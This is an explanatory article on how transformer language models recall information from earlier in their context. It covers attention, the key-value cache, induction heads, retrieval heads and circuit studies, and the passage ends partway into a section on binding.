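# In-Context Recall in Language Models and Whether It Counts as Memory

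## What happens when a language model uses something from earlier in its text?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The program predicts one small piece of text, adds it to the end, and predicts again from the longer text. Much of the output depends on material from further back, such as when a model answers a question about a document the user pasted in. *In-context recall* means using information from earlier in the text to produce something later. The term is neutral on whether this counts as memory.

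Suppose a user pastes in a long letter about a house renovation, which near the top names the plumber as Ilse Brandt. Two thousand words later, the user asks for the plumber's name and the model answers "Ilse Brandt". In the *memory description*, which uses terms like encoding, storing and forgetting, the model took in the name, kept it and remembered it when the question came. In the *lookup description*, the program compared lists of numbers, found a good match and copied the information attached to it.

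The lookup description and the memory description don't obviously conflict. A person also remembers a name through some physical process, and a full account of the neurons wouldn't show that the person had failed to remember. So the lookup description can be true without refuting the memory description, and the open question is whether the memory description is also true and adds anything. Existing usage doesn't settle much either. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the design behind most current language models, refers to "memory keys and values" in one part of the network, and Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the text available to a model to a "working memory". Both use "memory" as a convenient label, without arguing about what memory is.

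### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Its *context* is all the tokens it can use to predict the next one. Here, that means the letter, the question and any of the answer written so far. Its *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they ordinarily do not change while people use the model.

Most language models are *transformers*, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has 34 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the *residual stream* and treats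 it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes them similarly, with attention routing information across the text and MLPs often transforming it or retrieving facts held in the weights. Attention is the only route between positions in a standard transformer, so if the name at the top of the letter affects the answer at the bottom, attention must have carried it there, in one step or several.

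### How attention works

Attention is carried out by *attention heads*, several of which run in parallel in each layer. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors. The *query* represents what would be relevant at the current position, the *key* represents what a position can be found by, and the *value* is what that position contributes if its key matches the query. *Learning to Unknot* (2020), a paper on mathematical knots that uses attention, compares it to a database. An ordinary database finds the one key identical to the query and returns its value. Attention instead scores every key by its similarity to the query and returns a mixture of all the values, weighted by those scores.

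Vaswani and colleagues' formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. The product *QKᵀ* contains the dot product of every query with every key. To compute a dot product, the head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A large dot product means a good match. The head divides each dot product by the square root of *d_k*, the number of entries in a key, because dot products tend to grow with *d_k*, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large ones would hinder training. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each scaled dot product, or score, and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values. In models that generate text, a mask sets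 the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Take a head working at the last token of the user's question, and suppose for simplicity that it can draw on only three earlier positions: "Ilse", "tiles" and "invoice". Keys in Gemma 3 4B have 256 entries, so the divisor is 16. If the raw dot products are 64, 16 and 0, the match scores are 4, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (the excess over one is rounding). The output is therefore

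0.94 × value("Ilse") + 0.05 × value("tiles") + 0.02 × value("invoice"),

which is nearly a copy of the first value. Had "tiles" scored 3.5, the weights would have been roughly 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and the head would have handed on a blend.

This is harder with more than three positions. If 2,000 other positions each scored 0, each would still contribute 1 to the total, and a score of 4 would give "Ilse" less than 3% of the weight. It would need a score of a little over 10 to get back to 94%. The same margin therefore gives a match less weight in a longer text. Trained heads can produce larger margins, so this arithmetic doesn't show that a model will fail on long documents. Such failures do occur, though, and Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

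The head's output is still a vector. An output matrix converts it to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at the current position. Later layers process the sum, and a last step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 262,000 for Gemma 3. If the recall succeeds, "Ilse" gets the highest probability. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information is moved.

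In the first layer, the key at "Ilse" can't match a question about a plumber based on what the letter says, because the keys and values there reflect only the token itself and its place in the text. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist stresses in *information flow in transformers* that each layer can use only what the same layer computed at earlier positions, so early layers exchange crude information and later ones exchange heavily processed information. An early head might copy information about "plumber" to the position of the name, and a later head could then use it to find the name. Some heads, known as *induction heads*, specialise in repeated patterns. They find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and make the token that followed it more likely to come next.

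### The key-value cache

The program reuses saved results instead of redoing all this from the start for every new token. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) divides generation into two phases. In the first, *prefill*, the program runs the whole prompt through the layers and saves the keys and values of each position in the *key-value cache*. In the second, *decode*, it produces the answer token by token. For each new token, it computes queries, keys and values and adds the keys and values to the cache. It then compares the queries with the cached keys, averages the matching values and discards the queries.

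If "Ilse" and "Brandt" are single tokens, the lookup that produces "Ilse" happens at the last token of the prompt, at the end of prefill. The program then feeds "Ilse" back in as the newest token, and the model reads from the finished cache for the first time when it predicts "Brandt".

Keys and values can be saved safely because the mask prevents later text from changing the vectors at earlier positions, so computing them again would give the same result. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it on six small models. The tokens were identical, but generating them without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. These results are one reason to ask whether the cache is a true store or only a way to avoid repeating work.

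It is certainly large. The number of bytes it needs for each token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because each position has both a key and a value. Google DeepMind's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*, the configuration page for the model, lists 34 layers, four key-value heads and a head dimension of 256. (There are eight query heads, but they share keys and values in pairs, which halves the cache.) At two bytes per number this comes to

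2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes,

or about 136 KB per token. The word "plumber" takes up seven bytes as plain text. A letter of 2,000 words has at least 2,000 tokens, so its cache would fill nearly 280 MB.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much memory it needs per token. Of the six models that Qasim and colleagues compared, Qwen3-0.6B needs 112 KB per token, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needs only 28 KB despite having more than twice as many weights, because Qwen3-0.6B has four times as many key-value heads. Memory use also grows with context length, which can slow generation. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that when the context went from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens, the peak speed at which one graphics processor generated text with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by a factor of 77.

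The formula applies only if every layer keeps every token, which is not the case in Gemma 3 4B. Only five of its layers are *global* and attend to the whole context. The other 29 are *local* and cover a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, so the program can drop older entries from their part of the cache. Beyond the window, each further token adds only 20,480 bytes, all for the five global layers. At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes about 0.8 GB, compared with about 4.6 GB if every layer kept everything. The plumber's name is outside the window by the time the question arrives. The five global layers can still reach it directly, but the local layers could pass it along only in stages, through positions in between.

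The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that changing the mix of layers, even to seven local layers for each global one, barely affected the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens need nothing from thousands of words back, so it could stay almost the same even if the model got worse at recalling distant names. Google has kept the design in Gemma 4 31B, which has 50 local layers and ten global ones. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) puts the standard cache for those ten global layers alone at 2.5 GiB for 32,768 tokens.

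### A state that does not grow

Other designs avoid a growing cache. A recurrent model carries a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers that stands in for the whole earlier context. At each token, the program computes a new state from the old state and the new token, then predicts the next token from the new state. The state is the same size after a letter of 2,000 words as after one of 200,000, so there is no separate entry for "Ilse" to go back to, and whether the name is retained depends on the rule that updates the state. Some current models combine the two designs. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes recent Qwen models in which some layers use global attention with a growing cache, while the rest use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent method with a bounded state. The difference between the designs matters for choosing between the two descriptions, because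 "find the matching entry and copy it" fits a cache of separate entries much better than a single state that every token has altered.

### Context, weights and notes

A model can also produce a name that appears nowhere in its context. When asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" because training shaped its weights to make that answer likely. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, calls this "parametric memory", because weights are also called parameters. In in-context recall, the information comes from the text and the weights don't change. An experimenter can usually tell the two apart by changing "Ilse Brandt" to "Vera Lund" in the letter and asking again. If the answer changes too, it came from the context. This check is less reliable for famous facts, because the weights may make a different answer likely from the one in the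 letter, so experimenters have good reason to use invented names.

Many chatbots also keep notes in external files, which Anthropic calls "written memory". For example, a user mentions a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it to a file, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. Attention plays no part in keeping the file between conversations. Once the note is in the context, the model uses it through in-context recall, as it does any other text there.

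The same holds within a single long conversation. At every turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, up to a limit of a million tokens for Anthropic's leading models. Near that limit, the software has the model summarize the conversation and replaces the original text with the summary. If the summary leaves out the plumber's name, no attention head can retrieve it, because it is no longer in the context.

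## How do induction heads find and copy a repeated pattern?

After the model answers "Ilse" to the question about the plumber, an induction head can make "Brandt" more likely to come next, because "Ilse" is followed by "Brandt" in the letter. It can't have produced "Ilse" in the same way, because the user's question doesn't repeat the words that came before the name in the letter. Other heads, called retrieval heads, seem to produce "Ilse".

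If the text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head predicts B. A and B can be any tokens, including a pair that never occurred in training.

### The circuit on four tokens

Take the string A B C A. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict what comes next.

The *previous-token head* comes first. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at B then holds both B and a record that the token before it was A. Neither overwrites the other, because the head writes to a different part of the vector from the one that holds the token.

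The induction head sits in a later layer. It builds its queries from the token at the current position, but it builds its keys from the record of the preceding token. At the second A, the query therefore stands for "A", and the comparison comes out like this:

| Position | Token | Key (the token before) | Match with the query "A"? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no | A |
| 2 | B | A | yes | B |
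| 3 | C | B | no | C |
| 4 | A | C | no | A |

If the match scores 6 and the other three positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 about 99% of the weight. The head's output is then almost exactly the value vector at B, which the output matrix turns into a vector that raises the probability of B.

Once the model adds B to the text, the query at the new B matches the key at C, because B came before C, so the head promotes C. A single head can reproduce a long passage this way, one token at a time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which induction heads tend to continue with "sat on the mat". When there was no earlier match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined in 2021 attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

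### Matching and copying

The head finds B by means of A, and what it hands over is B. Researchers can test these two steps separately. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. It must pass two tests:

- *Prefix matching*: the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after the current token or the last few tokens.
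- *Copying*: the head's output raises the score of whatever token it attends to.

A head can be much better at either prefix matching or copying than at the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one head that scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, and another that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying. The second head reliably found the right place, but did little by itself to make the token there more likely. They guess that later layers need to process the head's output before it has that effect.

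Copying without prefix matching is common. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied whatever they attended to. None of them was an induction head, because none could select a token by matching the one before it to the current token.

### Why one layer is not enough

First-layer keys reflect only a token and its position, so the key at B doesn't record that A came before it. The query from the second A therefore can't use that fact to find B. Training could still make A's query match B's key, but only if B often follows A in the training data. The match would then be the same in every text, regardless of whether B had followed A in that text.

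In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head might learn the phrase "keep … in mind", so that at "in" it attends back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely as the next word. The word "in" affects only where the head attends, while "keep" determines which words become more likely. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes the erroneous "keep … in bay".

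*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how much information two parties must exchange when each holds part of the input. Roughly, a single layer gives the last position only a few weighted averages of the earlier text, which can't record which token followed which in a long text. With two layers, the first can record each token's predecessor at that token's position.

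*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for longer patterns, where the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding tokens. An earlier construction used three. A single layer is limited in how many lookups it can chain. In B D A B C A, one lookup from the final A gives B, and a second lookup, from that B, gives D. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer, attention-only model with *k* heads can't do *k* + 1 lookups in a row.

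What the circuit really needs is a key that contains the preceding token, and a second layer is just the usual way to get one. Olsson and colleagues showed this by changing the architecture. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here *σ(α)* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. One-layer models became much better at using earlier text only when they had these "smeared" keys.

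The recent preprint *Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test that used a simple linear readout to predict the next token from the model's vectors after one attention layer. With ordinary attention, the readout was right 0.86% of the time, compared with 0.78% by chance. When the keys also carried information about the preceding token, one layer was enough for the readout to recover the next token.

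### The evidence from 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads while working out, directly from the weights, what small transformers without MLPs compute. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, the only important interaction between layers was that a first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, supplied information for the keys of several second-layer heads. They tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the second-layer heads still attended to the expected positions.

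That explained one small model, but Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in transformers of any size. By in-context learning, they meant that a model predicts tokens better when it has more preceding text. They measured it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They studied 34 transformers at various points in training.

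In models with more than one layer, this ability appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before that, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower for the rest of training, which means the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. In the one-layer model they never formed, and the gap stayed small.

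The models' errors also changed. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A rule for copying earlier continuations would produce this mistake, which general improvement at English wouldn't obviously explain.

Still, the shared timing doesn't prove causation. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow both induction heads and other, equally important mechanisms to form. The timing is also weaker evidence for large models, because the researchers had only 15 training snapshots to compare.

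Smeared keys make induction heads easier to form, which allowed a stronger test of whether these heads cause the improvement. If they do, the improvement should come earlier in training. With smeared keys, deeper models did improve earlier, and one-layer models improved when they had not before. This is good evidence that induction heads are sufficient for a large gain, but it doesn't show whether they remain the main cause in a large model with many other heads.

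Researchers can test that more directly with *ablation*, which means disabling a component and seeing which behaviour gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and in small attention-only models almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They were more cautious about small models with MLPs, where some of the ability could come from attention and MLP layers working together, which would make the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if another head does the same job.

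The original 2022 study included no ablations of its full-scale models. Its evidence for those models is the timing, some examples and the similarity to smaller models, and the study describes this evidence as correlational. I think the study establishes what induction heads do and that small attention-only models depend on them, but it only makes the broader claim plausible for large models. Two years later, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) still described the link with the sudden change in training as an "interesting coincidence" and noted that researchers knew relatively little about how the heads emerge.

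### How training builds the circuit

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies that process in a model small enough to analyse mathematically. The model is given a list of item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label. In the experiments, the items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't learn the pairs during training. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer.

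If each vector has *D* entries, this network has 28*D*² weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training changes them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of *D*. In their experiments, just three of these ended up mattering:

- one makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the job of the previous-token head;
- one makes the repeated item attend to the label with the matching record;
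- one makes the output layer return the label that the second head has retrieved.

When they let only these three change, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly faster.

Training builds the parts in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them, starting with the output step. Before training, each head spreads its attention evenly, so it returns the average of all the vectors it can attend to. With ten pairs and the repeated item, there are 21 vectors. One of them is the correct label, so outputting the average is already slightly better than outputting nothing.

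The matching step develops next. Even an untrained first layer gives each label a little information about its own item, which the second layer can learn to use. Once those two steps work, the network gains a lot by attending precisely to the preceding item, and the previous-token step develops quickly. This may partly explain why induction heads appear suddenly in real models, since each part helps little until the others are in place.

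Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time until the whole circuit forms grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs makes it take about four times as long. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that the input vectors are at right angles, that only the three parameters can change, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. The result is a reason to expect induction heads to form more slowly with longer contexts, but nobody can use it to predict a large model's training time.

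### Partial matches

The table for A B C A shows an exact lookup, where each position either matches or doesn't. Attention is less strict, so a near match can get much of the weight, as "tiles" did with a score of 3.5.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what an induction circuit computes in that case in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They used sequences in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last *k* tokens. Each sequence has its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The circuit's first layer has *k* heads, which record the last *k* tokens at each position. The single head in its second layer compares the end of the text with the tokens before each earlier position.

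They proved that such a circuit can give the next token *m* the probability

$$P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{M}e^{\beta_M}N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{M}e^{\beta_M}N_M}$$

*M* is a pattern of matches, such as "the latest token matches and the one before it doesn't". *N_M* is the number of earlier positions whose preceding tokens match the end of the text in pattern *M*, and *N_M(m)* is the number of those positions that hold the token *m*. The exponent *β_M* is the sum of a weight *β* for each matching token, so a position's influence grows exponentially with the overlap. |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The terms with *κ* come from a special token at the start of the text and disappear without one.

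Suppose that *k* is 2, that *β* is 2 for each agreeing token, that there is no start token and that the text so far is A B C D B E A B. The last two tokens are A B, and there are six earlier positions to compare:

| Two tokens before | Token that followed | Tokens that agree with A B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | C | 2 | *e*⁴ ≈ 54.6 |
| B C | D | 0 | 1 |
| C D | B | 0 | 1 |
| D B | E | 1 | *e*² ≈ 7.4 |
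| B E | A | 0 | 1 |
| E A | B | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 66, so C gets a probability of 54.6/66, or about 0.83. E gets 0.11, B gets 0.03 from its two appearances, and A and D get about 0.02 each. An exact lookup would give C a probability of 1, and the circuit nearly does this when *β* is 10. When *β* is 0, the probabilities depend only on how often each token appears.

The partial matches become more useful if the text ends in C B instead, a pair that hasn't occurred before. An exact lookup would return nothing. The soft version uses the places where one of the two tokens matches, and gives C and B about 0.33 each, E 0.29 and D 0.04.

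The start token makes the prediction less certain in a different way. Suppose *β* is very large, so that only exact matches count, and the start token weighs as much as five exact matches, one for each token in a vocabulary of five. In the original text, the circuit then behaves as if every token had followed A B once more than it did. C gets a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 5), or one third, and each of the other four tokens gets one sixth. Statisticians call this add-one smoothing and use it to avoid treating something as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

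D'Angelo and colleagues then trained networks on sequences with *k* = 2 and five possible tokens. The trained networks, including standard two-layer transformers with MLPs, showed the attention patterns that the formula predicts. In one set of sequences, contexts with the same latest token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. On these sequences, the networks gave more weight to a match on the latest token than to a match on the older one. They also outperformed every rule tested that simply added a fixed amount to each count. A hand-built version with only two trainable numbers performed as well as the trained networks.

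In these networks, an induction head takes something like a weighted vote among all the earlier positions. "Find the entry and copy it" describes the special case in which one position has far more weight than the others. The networks are tiny and the data is artificial, so a head in a large model may be much closer to exact lookup.

### Matching by meaning

In the examples so far, tokens match only if they are identical. But a head in a later layer compares vectors that earlier layers have heavily processed. If those layers give "temple" and its German equivalent "Tempel" similar vectors, the head can match one with the other.

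Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that behave this way. They tested one on the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model worked through a translation, the head attended to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. This head scored only 0.20 on copying, which makes sense if its output still has to be translated.

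Another head recognized an invented classification. Each line of the text had a two-word phrase and a number for its category: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. After a new phrase, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, compared with roughly a quarter if its attention had been spread evenly. The head often did not attend to lines that shared a word with the new phrase but belonged to a different category, so it can't have relied only on repeated words.

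Both heads also pass the prefix-matching test on random tokens, so the same head can match both exact tokens and more abstract features. Olsson and colleagues suggest that exact copying may be a special case of a more general procedure: finding something similar and continuing in the same way. But they couldn't trace the mechanism in a model of that size, and they present these heads as anecdotal examples.

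The examples also don't establish how much *few-shot learning* depends on induction heads. In few-shot learning, a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, much like the classification above. Olsson and colleagues mainly measured how much prediction improved, on average, across ordinary text. Repeated names and phrases could account for much of that improvement, and a model might do well on this measure while using quite different heads to work out a new task.

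### What the circuit stores and when it reads

In the sequence A B C A, the induction head uses the key and value vectors stored at B's position in its layer. The key records that A came before, and the value records B. The model computes and caches both when it processes B, before the text indicates that A will return. Most such entries never match a later query. The weights contain the general procedure but no information about this particular A and B.

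The head makes the same comparison at every token, and the second A is just the first token whose query closely matches an earlier entry. Reading an entry doesn't change it, so a third A can match it again. If the text has A B in one place and A D in another, both entries match a later A, and the head returns a mixture of the two unless something else favours one. The entry must also still be available, so an induction head in one of Gemma 3 4B's local layers couldn't retrieve B once it had fallen outside the window.

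Some models seem to reach the same result by using token positions. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that adds position information to the residual stream. When the second A arrives, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position, which is 1. The induction head then adds one to this and attends to position 2, which holds B.

With this method, the entry at B needs no record of A. The model uses the order of the tokens to work out the connection, but only when it reaches the second A. Its prediction is the same as before, so the output alone doesn't show whether the model recorded in advance that B came after A.

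## How do models fetch a fact that is not part of a repeated sequence?

The letter about the renovation might never contain the word "plumber", only a sentence near the top saying that Ilse Brandt replaced the leaking pipes under the bath. If the user asks who the plumber was, the answer depends on that sentence, even though it shares almost no words with the question.

The NoLiMa benchmark tests this kind of recall by hiding one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking about it in different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The text doesn't include the opera house's location, so the model has to supply it from its weights. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test to texts of up to a million characters and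 requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer.

An induction head that matches exact tokens helps little here, because "Dresden" doesn't occur earlier in the text. Even if the text contained "Yuki has been to Dresden", a head that found "Dresden" would promote whatever came after it, but the answer comes before it.

The mask prevents the vector at "Yuki" from containing anything about the opera house, which comes later. The model therefore has to find a later position, such as "House", where the whole fact is available, and get from there to the name.

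### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such a lookup. It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but an exact-match induction head at the last word would find the earlier "to" and promote "the", the word after it.

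The circuit they found works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. Some induction heads supply the same information by attending to "went", the word after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up that record. They use it to change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
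3. *Name movers*, also at the final "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they find. With "John" suppressed, this is mostly "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues describe this as heads communicating through pointers, where one head passes on the location of a piece of information and another uses that location.

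The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, along one route through the network. If this reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John", the route mattered. The final circuit has 26 heads. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the model kept 87% of the lead.

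The full model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which builds on this work, reports an accuracy of only about 80% for GPT-2 small. The figures may not conflict, since the first ignores all tokens except the two names.

The circuit finds the name that hasn't been repeated, which is usually the name of the person who received the drink. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names were repeated, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When they added an extra mention of "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

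The account is also incomplete. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They searched for combinations of heads that would expose gaps in the account and found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer.

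Two heads in the circuit, called *negative name movers*, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the probability of whatever name they attend to. This effect is called *copy suppression*. S-inhibition heads, by contrast, change where other heads attend. In this task, copy suppression makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that it helps the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

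### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that do a similar job in long documents. They used the *needle-in-a-haystack* test, in which a model must answer a question about a sentence (the needle) hidden in unrelated text. One needle was a claim that nothing in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

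A head copies a needle token, by their definition, if the model outputs that token while the head gives its highest attention weight to the same token in the needle. The head's *retrieval score* is then

$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g_h* is the set of tokens that head *h* copied. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle would score 0.9.

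Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with the needle at ten depths in contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a *retrieval head* if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Models trained further for chat or longer contexts mostly kept the same retrieval heads.

When the researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. With only some of the high-scoring heads disabled, a model might recall the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With more of them disabled, it produced fluent but false answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

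Disabling retrieval heads also affected tasks other than finding artificial needles. It lowered a Mistral model's score on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%. It also impaired step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the problem. It had little effect when the model answered the same kinds of question directly, presumably from its weights.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition, which doesn't separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has produced "Dolores", an induction head attends to "Park" in the needle just as the model outputs "Park", so this counts as copying. A high score therefore doesn't show that a head can find the start of an answer without a repeated pattern. The definition also misses heads that carry useful information in another form, such as a link between the opera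 house and Dresden, because it counts only exact copies.

### Different heads at different steps

A score averaged over 600 tests also doesn't show what happens at each token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (February 2026), Lin, Li and colleagues applied the same copying test separately at every step of generation. Their needles were random strings of letters and digits, which the models couldn't have seen in training.

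| Model | Average number of heads copying per step | Heads that copied at least once | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4 mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |

The overlap is the number of heads active at both steps divided by the number active at one or both. If 13 heads are active at each step, an overlap of 0.28 means that about six heads are active at both.

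Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity, but their results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the 100 highest-scoring heads, about a tenth of the model's total, include nearly all the heads active at a typical step. The overlap between the heads active at a given step and the top 20 was 0.35, and it fell to 0.1236 when they extended the list to 100. This measure has to fall when the list is much longer than the set it is compared with. With 13 active heads, the overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed about 0.13, even if every active head is on the list, so 0.1236 is close to the maximum.

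Their ablations are better evidence that the changes matter. At each step, they ran the model once to see which heads were copying, disabled those heads and generated the token again. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list. But the comparison favours choosing heads at each step, because those heads are already known to be copying the token, while some heads on the fixed list would have been inactive anyway.

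In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, researchers disabled increasing numbers of the active heads. Several of the top 20 heads then began copying in their place, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled. So the usual retrieval heads can't replace whichever heads are active at a given moment.

They also found that the model's final vector at one step predicted which heads would copy at the next two steps, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.92. They interpret this as internal planning, but it could also just reflect that a model halfway through copying a long string is likely to continue.

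Lin and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to combine several facts, to test whether the pattern extended beyond exact copying. They scored each head by how much attention it gave to the relevant facts. The active heads again varied between steps, and disabling them again hurt performance the most. But when the researchers used five heads to select relevant passages for the model, choosing the heads afresh at each step clearly beat using a fixed set in only one of five models. It was slightly better in three and worse in Llama 3.2 3B.

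Wu and colleagues had already found some of this variation. Twelve heads in one version of Llama 2 copied at least part of the needle in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases. Together, the two studies suggest that a model uses a small group of heads very often and different heads from a larger pool at different moments.

### Keeping track of what belongs to whom

When a text mentions several people, a model has to do more than find the right part of the text. A letter might give the names of a plumber, an electrician and a tiler, and the model has to connect each name with the right trade. Researchers call this *binding*.

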